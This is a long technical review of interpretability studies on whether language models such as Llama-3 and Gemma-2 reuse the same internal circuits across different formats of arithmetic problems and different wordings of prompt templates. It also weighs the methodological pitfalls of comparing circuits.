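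For Llama-3.1-8B, they compared loading with simpler ways of predicting a correct answer. Two were probes, classifiers trained on 2,000 numeral problems to predict from the model's activations whether it would be right. The probes worked well on numerals, but on words they were no better than loading, which can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. Entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, was a better predictor than loading. It accounted for 11.9% of the variation in correctness in English, compared with 11.0% for loading, 20.4% compared with 5.3% in Spanish, and 11.1% compared with 6.0% in Italian. Entropy also needs no extra runs of the model, so it is the better choice for someone who only wants to know whether to trust an answer. Loading adds some information beyond entropy, and it connects the failure to a particular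 part of the model.

When the researchers picked samples in which Llama-3.1-8B got 80% of the answers right in every format, a circuit from any format, not just numerals, predicted accuracy in any other, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.53. A circuit found only on numeral problems that the model got wrong barely predicted accuracy, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.11. That circuit came from 400 problems instead of 1,600, so noise may explain some of the drop. Still, the results fit a single arithmetic circuit that every format uses to some extent, which is surprising because the circuits share so few neurons.

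### Evidence for a shared circuit

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, found much more similarity between numerals and number words. They used EAP-IG to score all the edges in five models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2b, and kept the top 2.5%. One task was to complete "The answer to 2 * 1 + 3 = is", and another was the same problem with both the question and answer in English words. They then tested whether a circuit from one task could do the other.

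In Qwen3-8B, the numeral circuit had a faithfulness of 0.60 on numerals and 0.53 on words. The word circuit had a faithfulness of 0.57 on words and 0.61 on numerals, so it was slightly more faithful on numerals than the numeral circuit. In Gemma-2-2b, the numeral circuit was more faithful on words (0.36) than the word circuit (0.31).

However, some of this transfer has nothing to do with addition. Kisako and colleagues also had the models spell out an expression without calculating it, turning "2 * 12 + 3" into "two times twelve plus three". In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for this task reached 0.48 on numeral arithmetic, and the circuit for the reverse task reached 0.54. In Llama-3.1-8B, even a circuit for naming the category of a word (roses are flowers) reached 0.34, compared with 0.58 for the numeral circuit. These circuits probably include general components that process the prompt and produce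 an answer. When Kisako and colleagues limited each circuit to the size its own task required, the spelling circuits did worse on arithmetic. The circuits for numerals and words are clearly similar, but less of that similarity comes from arithmetic than the raw transfer scores suggest.

In another 2026 experiment, researchers searched three Llama-3 models for neurons that do arithmetic, like the heuristic neurons Nikankin and colleagues had found. They searched separately using plain symbols, Python code and word problems, then kept the neurons found in all three. In Llama-3-8B, the shared set they examined for addition had 784 neurons.

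In a keep-only test, they replaced the activations of all MLP neurons in the late layers, except these shared ones, with averages. With roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer left intact, the model could add and subtract almost as well as before in every format. In a knockout test, they disabled only the shared neurons, and performance quickly collapsed. Disabling the same number of random neurons had little effect. The late layers can therefore do arithmetic in all three formats with the same neurons, and need those neurons to do it well.

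It's less clear that each neuron has the same role in every format. The researchers labelled the neurons by the patterns they responded to, such as a range of answers or a remainder. On average over the four operations, only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same labels in all three formats, with 53.9% for addition and 20.1% for multiplication. This test is strict, because a neuron can have several labels and one extra label prevents a match. The agreement is still far above chance, since randomly shuffled labels matched exactly for about 5% of neurons in addition and 2% in multiplication. A more lenient measure, the average overlap between a neuron's labels in two formats, gave 0.75. For multiplication the overlap was 0.76, but shuffled labels gave 0.57, so much of that overlap would be expected by chance.

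### Why the overlaps differ so much

These experiments seem to disagree about whether a change of format changes the circuit. Much of the disagreement comes from what they compared.

| | De Varda and colleagues | Kisako and colleagues | Heuristic neurons in Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formats | Numerals and number words in three languages | Numerals and English number words | Plain symbols, code and word problems |
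| Parts compared | MLP neurons in all layers, at the last prompt token | Edges between attention heads and MLPs throughout the model | MLP neurons in the late layers, at the last prompt token |
| Size of circuit | Top 1% of neurons | Top 2.5% or 5% of edges, or enough for a faithfulness of 0.85 | Up to several hundred neurons per layer |
| Answer scored | All tokens | First token | A number from 0 to 999, which is a single token |

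The form of the answer probably matters. In the Llama-3 experiment, the model had to produce the same answer token, such as 66, in every format. If a model answers "forty-four plus twenty-two" in words, its last layers have to promote a token for "sixty" instead. Neurons that promote 66 then help little, even if earlier neurons have added the numbers in the same way. Because de Varda and colleagues included the last layers in their circuits, some of the difference they found may come from writing the answer rather than from adding.

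Kisako and colleagues also used number words as answers, but they compared whole attention heads and MLPs. Two formats can use different neurons in the same MLP and still share every edge into and out of it. The researchers also scored only the first token, which for "twenty-seven" may be just "twenty", so a circuit could do well without finding the exact sum. Their problems were easier too, with no number above 50. By first-token scoring, Llama-3.1-8B got 85% of them right in words.

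The Llama-3 researchers also searched for neurons only on problems that the model had solved, while De Varda and colleagues averaged over all usable problems, most of which the typical model failed in Spanish and Italian. Including failures could lower the overlap even if the model has only one circuit for adding. A neuron's attribution score depends on how much its activation changes between the two prompts, so if the numbers or the sign never reach the neuron in a usable form, its score is close to zero. It then drops out of the circuit, and other neurons take its place in the top 1%. This looks the same as a switch to another mechanism, even though the usual mechanism may have received bad inputs.

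A circuit in which three quarters of the neurons change with the format could still contain a shared core that does the adding, because the circuit is large. Llama-3.1-8B has about 460,000 MLP neurons, so the top 1% is about 4,600. At the average English overlap, about 1,150 of these would also be in the numeral circuit, which is more than the 784 neurons in the shared set for addition in Llama-3-8B. The comparison is rough because the methods and formats differ.

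### How the numbers reach the adding layers

The shared neurons are in the late layers. The experiment did not alter the attention heads or earlier layers, which find the numbers in the text and bring them together. The format makes a much larger difference in those parts.

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, looked for the least communication between tokens that Llama-3-8B needs for arithmetic. They divided the model into three stages:

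1. In layers 0 to 14, no token learns anything about the other numbers in the prompt. To ensure this, the researchers replaced each token's activations with an average over prompts that had the same token in that position but different numbers elsewhere.
2. In layers 15 and 16, the last token can read from all the others.
3. From layer 17 on, the last token works alone.

With these restrictions, the model still solved 99.5% of the three-number sums that it could solve without them. The second stage needed few attention heads, as the model kept about 95% accuracy with only five of the 64 heads in those two layers. Three of the important heads read the first, second and third number respectively.

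Mamidanna and colleagues then applied the same restrictions to other formats, all with the numbers written in digits. The full model solved over 99% of the addition problems in each format.

| Format | Addition problems still solved under the restrictions |
|---|---|
| The sum of 44 and 22 is | 100% |
| If you add 44 to 22, you will get | 99.5% |
| John has 44 cookies. Jane has 22 cookies. Together they have | 0.5% |
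| a = 44; b = 22; print(a + b) # should print | 0.1% |

This test alone suggests that Llama-3-8B has a different circuit for word problems and code, but the neuron experiment found that the model's late layers use many of the same neurons for both. The two results are compatible if the formats differ in how the numbers get to the last token but share the calculation that follows. Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that word problems and code need extra components for understanding the text. The averages still contained the operation to perform, since only the numbers varied, so the model probably lacked a way to get the numbers to the last token. In the Python example, the model may first have to link each value to its variable, which the restrictions would prevent.

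Code may differ from other formats in general, not only in arithmetic. In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) replaced the activations at the last token of a prompt with those from the same piece of reasoning in another format. When activations from English prose replaced those from mathematical notation, 65 to 73% of the ten most likely next tokens stayed the same, averaged over layers. When they replaced those from Python, only 16 to 22% did. But the prompts already contained the conclusion, and the model predicts that code will continue as code. The gap may therefore reflect what the model has to write next more than how it reasons.

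Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, traced how models solve word problems without chain of thought (CoT), which means writing out the reasoning before the answer. In Llama-3 8B, information about the operation, such as that "buys" calls for addition, reaches the last token around layers 13 and 14. The numbers follow in layers 15 and 16, and the MLPs start to calculate the answer around layer 18. Feucht and colleagues also located the addition in plain sums at layer 18 in Llama-3.1-8B, so the model seems to use its usual method of addition once it has worked out what to add.

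To check this order, Cheng and colleagues copied the last token's activations from one story into another, one layer at a time. The first story required 5 + 3 = 8 and the second required 11 − 7 = 4.

- At layers 13 and 14, the answer 18 became more likely. This is 11 + 7, the operation from the first story applied to the numbers from the second.
- At layers 15 and 16, 18 became less likely and 8 more likely, because the numbers from the first story were now arriving too.
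- By layer 18, the model gave 8.

Neither story has 18 as its answer, so the model must have applied the copied operation to the numbers in its own prompt. The operation is therefore an input to the calculation that can be copied from one prompt to another.

### Whether a repair only copies the answer

The Llama-3 researchers used a similar method to repair mistakes. They took problems that the model had solved in code or as a word problem but failed in plain symbols. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, did worst at multiplication in symbols, getting 21% right, compared with 48% in word problems and 73% in code. The researchers then copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85% of the multiplications. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected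 almost none.

The researchers conclude that the failed runs had the right circuit in the wrong state, but the copied activations may simply have contained the answer. The shared neurons promote answers directly, so copying in their activations from a successful run could make the model give the right answer even if it had used some other mechanism in the failed run while these neurons were idle. The repair would then have bypassed the faulty mechanism without showing what it was.

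Copying activations from a sum with different numbers makes the problem visible. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, did this in Llama-3-8B with three-digit sums written in numerals. Yan replaced all the activations at the last token of one sum with those from another sum. When Yan did this at layer 17 or later, the model gave the other sum's answer every time, and at earlier layers it never did. The pattern reversed when Yan instead replaced the activations at all the other tokens.

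A late patch thus makes the model output the donor's answer, whatever numbers are in its own prompt. When the donor is the same problem in another format, that answer is also correct, so copying the answer can be mistaken for repairing the circuit. The two experiments aren't equivalent, because Yan replaced the whole state of the last token, while the repair changed only some of the neurons in each layer. Still, a 97% repair rate is weak evidence that the recipient was using the shared circuit before the patch. It is better evidence that the late layers represent answers in the same way in all three formats, since otherwise the recipient couldn't have used the donor's answer.

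The depth of the patch also affects what it transfers. Yan counts layers from 1, so layer 17 is the one that Mamidanna and colleagues call 16. The last token finishes collecting the numbers there, and the main calculation seems to come slightly later. A patch at layer 17 probably supplies the donor's numbers and leaves the recipient to add them, while a patch at layer 25 supplies a finished sum. Both patches produce the same output, so the output alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

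Cheng and colleagues also used a donor story with letters in place of numbers, so its solution was *x* − *y* and it had no numerical answer to copy. When they copied its activations into a story about 5 + 3 at around layer 15, the model's answer changed from 8 to 2. The donor could only have supplied the instruction to subtract, so the model must have calculated 5 − 3 from the numbers in the second story. This also worked with multiplication and division, and when the two stories had unrelated wording. It is much stronger evidence for a shared mechanism than the repairs, though the experiment transfers only the operation and doesn't test number words.

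A similar test could determine why a model fails when a sum is written in words. Researchers could take a sum that the model solves in numerals but not in words, and copy only the representations of the two numbers from the numeral run into the word run, before the model starts to add. If the answer became correct, the error would be in how the model represents the number words. If the model still failed, the error would be in the addition or in writing the result.

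### Failures before and after the calculation

Some evidence from larger models suggests that bad inputs are a common cause of failure. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B the same 336 arithmetic problems with only the digits changed to 20 other scripts, such as Devanagari and Thai. Accuracy fell by about 66 to 87% on average.

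The models could read many of these digits, and all four correctly converted every Devanagari number in a separate test. Yet in a statistical analysis that left out Gemini, the odds of a correct calculation in Devanagari were only about a seventh of those with ordinary digits. Telling the models which script was used made no noticeable difference. Giving them a list that matched each digit to its ordinary equivalent helped most. These results fit the idea that the models can do the arithmetic once they have the numbers in a familiar form. But they don't show what happens inside the models, because the researchers looked only at answers, and the list may have helped by prompting the models to write out a conversion first.

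When models fail word problems, they more often fail at the calculation than at finding the expression to calculate. Cheng and colleagues tested these two steps separately. Without written reasoning, the models were better at writing the right expression than at evaluating it. Letting four of them reason in writing raised their accuracy on evaluating expressions by 59 percentage points on average, but by only 7 points on finding the expression when letters replaced the numbers. A model that fails a word problem may therefore have found the right expression and then failed at arithmetic that it would also get wrong if given the problem in symbols.

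The fault can also come after the calculation. On questions about months, Llama-3.1-8B first adds ordinary numbers, then converts the total into a month. Feucht and colleagues took questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, and copied the intermediate result into an ordinary sum. Copying an answer is useful here because it reveals what the failed run had calculated. In 63% of these tests, the model produced the correct total, which is 30 in this example. It had used the shared circuit and added correctly, but failed to turn 30 into June. Some of the sums in words that had a high loading but a wrong answer may have failed in the same way, with the model calculating the right number and then outputting the wrong word.

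## Rewording a task without changing it

Rewording a sum can leave its numerals and answer unchanged, whereas writing the numbers as words changes their tokens and often those of the answer. For example, "What is the sum of 20 and 40?" can be reworded as "How much is 20 plus 40?" If a model used a different circuit for each question, the phrasing would have to be the reason.

Rewording an addition problem mostly doesn't change how the model solves it, at least in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Rai and colleagues found circuits for two-number sums in symbols, three-number sums in symbols, and three differently worded questions. They then ran each circuit on the prompts of another version. Four of the pairs they compared differed only in phrasing, or in using a question instead of symbols. In three of these pairs, each circuit's faithfulness on the other version was within about 0.03 of that version's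 own circuit. In the fourth, this was true of only one of the two circuits. In another pair, the three-number circuit also worked on two-number sums, but not the reverse. The circuits don't work on every task, since the two-number circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.04 on a task about names.

### Three tasks built from templates

Most research on wording uses other tasks, which even small models do well. Researchers write a few templates, which are sentence patterns with slots, and fill the slots with different names or nouns. Three tasks come up repeatedly:

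- Indirect object identification (IOI). After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary".
- Subject-verb agreement. After "The book on the table", it should continue with a singular verb.
- Greater-than. After "The war lasted from the year 1345 to the year 13", it should give two digits higher than 45.

### Where the subject stands in the sentence

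Subject-verb agreement provides the most striking evidence that wording changes the circuit. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts and compared every pair. The templates formed two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group but sharing almost nothing between groups. Noise can't explain this, because it would also have reduced the overlap within each group.

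Wu and colleagues conclude that the model has redundant algorithms, like a program with one procedure for template A and another for template B. They add that nobody can list every possible template, so a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find.

Wu and colleagues' templates differ in more than wording. Two of their prompts are "The teachers the parent" and "The senators like to watch television shows and". The verb has to agree with "parent", the last word, in the first prompt and with "senators", near the start, in the second. The noun that determines the verb comes last in six of the 15 sentence patterns and earlier in the other nine. Wu and colleagues don't say which templates belong to which group, but the noun's position plausibly separates them. When the noun comes last, the information about whether it is singular or plural is already at the position where the model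 predicts the verb. When it comes earlier, attention heads have to move that information to that position. A model could therefore follow one rule (find the subject and match it) and still need different components to do so.

The circuits for these two prompts had 712 and 754 edges and shared about 164. Wu and colleagues ran "The teachers the parent" using the circuit from the senators prompt. The correct verb form was more probable than the wrong one by 0.12 in the full model and by 0.07 in the prompt's own circuit. In the senators circuit, the wrong form was more probable by 0.22. So the two circuits aren't interchangeable, though this is a single pair that the researchers picked to show that such failures can happen.

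The researchers could test this explanation with circuits they already have. Two of their patterns, "The [noun] from the [nouns]" and "The [noun] next to the [nouns]", use different words but keep the subject in the same place. If the circuits for these two patterns match, and both differ from the circuit for "The teachers the parent", the position of the subject matters more than the wording.

In the greater-than task, the wording doesn't seem to vary. The templates appear to differ only in the tens digit of the starting year, so 1345 and 1372 would count as two templates even though only the input has changed. The circuits for the digits 1 to 9 also formed a smooth continuum instead of separate groups.

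### Sparse models

If redundant circuits are wasteful, a model with fewer weights to spare might merge them. Wu and colleagues tested this on models that other researchers had trained on Python code with most weights set to zero, which is known to make circuits smaller. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another was to continue correctly after "else" or "elif", which take different punctuation.

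One experiment compared a sparse model, with 3.7 million nonzero weights out of 110 million, with the ordinary model closest to it in performance. On the quotation-mark task, circuits from different templates had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.31 in the sparse model and 0.37 in the ordinary one. On the other task, the overlap was 0.39 in both models. Sparsity therefore hadn't made the circuits overlap more.

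Among the sparse models, those with fewer nonzero weights had more overlap between templates. But the overlap between the two tasks rose too, so the models may have been reusing more of their parts for everything. The overlaps are more than ten times what would be expected by chance, so templates in the sparse models share much more than the two groups in GPT-2 small do.

### The order of two names

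Indirect object identification (IOI) allows a cleaner comparison because researchers can vary the wording and the position of the answer separately. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) used 15 wordings, such as "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden" and "Friends Jack and Kelly found a basketball at the garden". They wrote two versions of each wording, one with the answer as the first name and one with it as the second, and made 100 prompts for each version.

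Their method traces a circuit for a single prompt without patching in activations from another:

1. Choose an attention head and two tokens that it connects.
2. Split what earlier components have written at those tokens into small pieces. Each piece is one component's output along one direction that the head can read.
3. Remove the most influential pieces until the head no longer attends strongly to that pair of tokens. Franco and colleagues call the removed pieces signals.
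4. Repeat the process for the heads that wrote these signals.

A model can use the same heads for two prompts but send different signals between those heads. Comparing only which heads or edges it uses would miss this difference.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two clusters according to the order of the names. Within each cluster, the 15 wordings made no clear difference. This is good evidence that the model's circuit depends on the position of the answer but not on much of the wording.

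Head 9.9, which copies a name to the output, was active in both clusters but received very different signals. When the answer was the second name, as with Kelly in the example above, four heads marked it as the second item in a pair. Another head wrote the same feature at the final "to", and head 9.9 connected the two. This can't work when the answer is the first name, so head 9.9 then relied on vaguer signals about parallel structure.

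That is closer to a difference in algorithm than a list of different edges would be, because the model seems to use a different property to find the name. But the labels come from a language model that read examples of text where the signal was strong, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. The detailed comparison also uses only one representative circuit from each cluster. A useful test would be to remove the "second item" signal, which should hurt the model's performance when the answer is the second name and have little effect when it is the first.

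### What the groups mean in other models

The same prompts produced a different pattern in Pythia-160M. Its circuits formed many small clusters according to wording, with little sign of a split by name order. On its own, this looks as if the model uses a separate method for each wording.

Franco and colleagues then compared a typical circuit for "were working at the store" with one for "were commuting to the station". Most of the same heads appeared in both, and their signals matched closely. But in the second sentence, which contains the word "to" twice, head 4.5 also helped to mark the second "to" as the one that introduces the answer. The model had to handle this extra ambiguity, but it seems to have found the name in much the same way. Clustering can put circuits with such small differences into separate groups, so the clusters alone don't show how much the method changed.

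Gemma-2-2b, the model used in the main studies of addition, fell between the two. Its circuits tended to separate by name order, but the boundary was blurred, and neither order nor wording explained the clusters well. For two wordings whose clusters overlapped, some heads received almost identical signals under both, while others received unrelated signals. The model is apparently sensitive to details of the prompt that the researchers didn't track.

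In all three models, Franco and colleagues found clearer groups when they compared signals than when they compared only which components took part. The same was true when they translated the prompts. The multilingual model mGPT used mostly the same heads and MLPs for IOI prompts in English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, but some of the signals were specific to one language.

### A circuit that outlasts its algorithm

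Researchers had already found a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small and described its algorithm in three steps: find the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that is left. This algorithm leaves no name to output if both names occur twice, for example if a prompt introduces Mary and John, then says that Mary was on the phone and that John gave someone a drink. Yet Rai and colleagues found that GPT-2 small got 68% of such prompts right, where guessing between the two names would give 50%. Larger models got nearly all of them right.

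Nainani and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reported that the known circuit keeps working on prompts where its supposed algorithm should fail. The circuit stays largely the same, but the accepted description of its algorithm doesn't cover what it does. That description was probably too narrow, since researchers had based it on one kind of prompt. The agreement templates pose the reverse problem, because a new circuit may be carrying out the same rule.

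### Paraphrased instructions

The prompts so far are sentences for the model to complete, but people more often give a model instructions, which they can phrase in many ways. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) studied models that grade text, for instance by rating the similarity of two sentences from 1 to 5. They found the circuits for this grading in five open models from the Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families.

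Circuits found after paraphrasing the instructions overlapped the original ones about as much as circuits from two halves of the same data overlap each other. Paraphrasing therefore had no clear effect beyond the usual noise. The studies of addition in Gemma-2-2b lacked this baseline of comparing two halves of the same data. The comparison can still miss a small effect, and the larger the noise, the larger the change it can miss. The only rewording that noticeably reduced the overlap was renaming the labels that mark the parts of the prompt.

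Changing the form of the answer had a larger effect. Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. Feldhus and colleagues examined 17 of the model's attention heads on another task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Three contributed to both ratings and yes-or-no answers, nine only to ratings, and five only to yes-or-no answers. They conclude that the model forms one judgment and that separate late components turn it into a rating or a yes-or-no answer. Writing answers in number words may affect arithmetic circuits in the same way.

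According to Franco and colleagues, *Query Circuits* (Tung-Yu Wu and Fazl Barez, 2025) explains the answer to one prompt by combining the circuits from several paraphrases of it. This method relies on overlap between the paraphrases' circuits.

### Instructions and examples

A larger change is to replace the instruction with examples. "The capital city of Japan is" and "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:" have the same answer but almost no words in common. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for attention heads whose output describes the task. They converted each head's output into the words it would promote. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, head 25 in layer 16 promoted words such as "cities" for both prompts. The head can't have copied the word from the second prompt, which contains no form of "city".

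Across 17 simple tasks, instructions and examples shared an average of 73% of these heads, which Yang and colleagues call lexical task heads. The criterion for including a head was lenient, since only one of its ten highest-scoring words had to describe the task, in at least a tenth of the prompts. The figure also covers only prompts the model answered correctly.

Patching gives better evidence that the heads do the same job in both cases. Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' activations over many prompts and inserted the averages, scaled up by various amounts, into bare prompts such as "Japan:", which the model had got wrong. Averages from five wordings of the instruction and from example prompts improved accuracy in similar ways. Averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, didn't have the same effect. An average over many countries doesn't contain the answer for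 Japan, so the patch couldn't simply copy the answer, as it could in the arithmetic repairs. The patches restored about 10% to 90% of the performance, depending on the task.

The shared heads also help explain why wording affects accuracy so much. On one set of antonyms, Llama-3.1-8B was up to four times as accurate with some prompts as with others. Prompts that led to wrong answers activated fewer of the lexical task heads, and more weakly. Strengthening these heads corrected some of the errors. A prompt can therefore fail because the model makes too little use of its usual mechanism, just as models used the numeral circuit less on the arithmetic problems written in words that they got wrong.

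Yang and colleagues cite earlier research on another set of heads, which produce vectors called function vectors. These vectors also specify which task the model should perform, but instructions and examples rely on mostly different heads to produce them. The same change of prompt can therefore look as if the model is reusing a mechanism or switching to another, depending on which heads a researcher studies.

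### Which changes matter

Rai and colleagues ran the broadest test, which included the addition questions. They compared 136 pairs of task variants, counting each model separately, and checked whether the circuit for each variant also worked on the other. In the boxes task, the model has to say which object is in which box, and in sequence completion, it has to continue a repeated list.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
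|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions, but this may overstate how much the circuits differ. A transfer counted as a failure if the borrowed circuit's faithfulness fell below that of the variant's own circuit by more than a margin for noise, typically about 0.06. Rai and colleagues estimated the margin by resampling the test prompts, without finding the circuit again on a new batch. A second circuit found for the same variant might therefore sometimes have failed too.

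The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are harder to dismiss, but they don't show an effect of wording alone. The three from the boxes task differ in which list item the question is about. In the four from IOI, the changes include replacing the names with labels such as "Person X". Even the passive version of IOI changes the missing person's role. That person receives the drink in "John gave a drink to" but gives it in "John was given a drink by".

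The best evidence that rewording changes the circuit therefore comes from rewordings that move the deciding word, such as changing the order of the names in GPT-2 small. Moving the subject probably has a similar effect, but nobody has separated it from the other differences between the agreement templates. Rephrasing that leaves the deciding words in place has had little effect in GPT-2 small on IOI, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on addition, and in the models that grade text. Pythia-160M is the main exception, though the two circuits that researchers examined closely in that model worked in nearly the same way.

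## When different circuits do not mean different computations

Much of the evidence for algorithmic instability, including that of Sun and colleagues, depends on the inference that if a model uses different components for two versions of a task, it solves them in different ways. Researchers can't check this inference on addition in Gemma-2-2b without knowing the model's algorithms, but they can check it on a task that gives a model no reason to change its method. If the circuits still differ there, the inference is unreliable.

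### Copying common and rare words

Bayat Makou and colleagues used a copying task. The model reads five unrelated words, a sixth word, ten distractor words, and then the first five words again, and it should continue with the sixth. In a shorter version with letters, the model would read "A B C D K Q X A B C" and the answer would be D. The rule is the same whatever the words are.

They varied only how common the words were in the Pythia models' training text. They made four groups of 703 words, from rare to common, each with the same mix of word lengths, and took all the words in a prompt from one group. A fifth condition mixed the groups in proportion to how often the words occur. The five Pythia models had between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The four larger models copied at least 92.9% of the words correctly in every condition, while the smallest copied 30 to 67%.

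For each model and condition, the researchers drew three separate sets of prompts and found a circuit for each set, for a total of 75 circuits. They used ACDC, an older method that starts with the whole model and removes an edge whenever doing so barely changes the output.

| Model | Jaccard overlap, same condition | Jaccard overlap, different conditions | Circuit's accuracy on its own condition | Circuit's accuracy on the others |
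|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In every model, circuits from the same condition overlapped slightly more than circuits from different conditions, and the gap was too consistent to be chance. Word frequency therefore affects which edges ACDC selects, but most of the difference between circuits is unrelated to frequency. In Pythia-1.4B, the overlap is only 0.385 even within a condition, compared with 0.366 between conditions. Someone who compared one rare-word circuit with one common-word circuit would see that each lacked almost half of the other's edges, and might conclude that the model has two ways of copying.

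The accuracies in the table suggest that the circuits all do the same job, because they lose only 1 to 3 points on words from other conditions. The circuits only look specialized, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call phantom specialization.

### What the specific edges do

To see what the differing edges contribute, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges that appear in the circuits for all five conditions. They then added the edges specific to one condition and compared the gains:

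$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain in accuracy on the other conditions}}{\text{gain in accuracy on the edges' own condition}}$$

In Pythia-1.4B, edges specific to one condition raised accuracy by 0.756 on that condition and by 0.733 on the others, a ratio of 0.97. Across the five models, the ratio ranged from 0.81 to 0.97, so edges specific to rare words helped nearly as much with common words as with rare ones. Random edges added very little. Only 1 to 2% of the condition-specific edges recurred in all three circuits for their condition, compared with 57 to 82% of the edges common to all conditions.

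In every model, adding the "specific" edges closed the entire gap between the common edges and the full circuit on those edges' own condition. The test therefore seems to have added all the remaining edges, including those that several conditions share. If so, the ratio mostly confirms that whole circuits transfer well. In a separate result for the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of that gap, which leaves almost nothing for the edges found in only one.

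The condition an edge came from still had a small advantage, of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. This advantage disappeared when the researchers set the disrupted edges to zero instead of giving them values from another prompt. But zeroing also ruined the larger models' accuracy, so an advantage would have been hard to see.

Transfer was uneven, and this result is the hardest to reconcile with the claim of a single mechanism. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for the two rarer groups were 92.1% accurate on the two more common groups, but circuits for the more common groups were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, because the rare-word circuits had more edges. They repeated the experiment on subject-verb agreement, where rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Transfer efficiency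 on that task was 0.94 to 0.99.

They also compared the conditions without using circuits. They took the model's internal state at the last token of one prompt, inserted it into a prompt with words from another group, and checked whether the model gave the first prompt's answer. In the four larger models it did so at least 94% of the time, and it hardly mattered whether the two prompts used words from the same group. However, the swap worked best in late layers, and in two of these four models, in the last one. By then the model has probably found the word, so the swap may only have moved a finished answer, like the late patches between sums. The result shows that the model represents the answer in the same form for rare and common words, but it is weaker evidence of how the model found the answer.

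The models did settle on rare words clearly later than common ones, after 78 to 90% of their layers compared with 61 to 72%. The cause is unknown.

### A model that really does switch

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it would have found a real one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small models on a task in which a cue at the start of each prompt determined which of two rules applied. One rule was to find an earlier occurrence of a given token and copy what came after it. The other was to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorized table.

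In six of the seven models that learned both rules, disabling the attention heads above the first layer broke the copying but left the table intact, and disabling the MLPs did the opposite. So the researchers knew, before looking for any circuits, that these six models used different mechanisms depending on the cue.

They then ran the same circuit analysis as before. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly from one set of prompts to another. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. Each circuit got only 58% right on the other rule, in a test where the wrong answer was the one its own rule would give. Transfer efficiency was −0.06, so each circuit's specific edges were useless for the other rule.

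Transfer efficiency separates the two cases better than overlap does. It is −0.06 in one case and 0.97 in the other, while the overlap of 0.21 isn't far from the 0.366 in Pythia-1.4B.

Because this control is a sharp, artificial switch in a small model, it doesn't show that the tests would catch two mechanisms competing inside a model trained on ordinary text. Bayat Makou and colleagues also point out that their transfer test could miss an advantage smaller than 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Their circuits treat an edge as the same at every position in the text, so they can't show whether a model uses it at different positions for different words. The team studied one family of models and two tasks, and found only three circuits per condition.

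They did not test arithmetic. Copying follows one simple rule for every word, whereas longer sums have more columns and more carries, which could lead a model to change its method. The closest they came to changing the length was a version of the task for Pythia-160M without the ten distracting words. Circuits for the short and long prompts overlapped by 0.54, with a transfer efficiency of 0.97. They also found the circuits using prompts without solved examples, whereas both studies of Gemma-2-2b included such examples. The frequency result shows that different circuits can carry out the same computation, but not whether they do so for addition in Gemma-2-2b.

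### Why one computation can have several circuits

Suppose either of two routes through a model can carry the same information. ACDC can remove one of them without harm, but then it has to keep the other. A slight difference between two batches of prompts can decide which one it removes. The circuits it finds for the two batches will then contain different routes, even if the model uses both routes on every prompt.

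Models contain spare routes. For example, backup heads take over when researchers disable the usual ones, which is known as the Hydra effect. This is not evidence that the model switches to those heads in ordinary use. Routes can also run in parallel without any intervention. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a study of Llama-2 7B in which several routes wrote the same answer at once, each drawing on a different part of the text.

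A more basic problem is that one network can have several valid explanations. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a proof of concept by other researchers, who trained small networks on Boolean functions, which turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. They listed every explanation that passed the usual tests. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour without error, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the network's internal activations. The number of valid explanations grew quickly with the size of the network.

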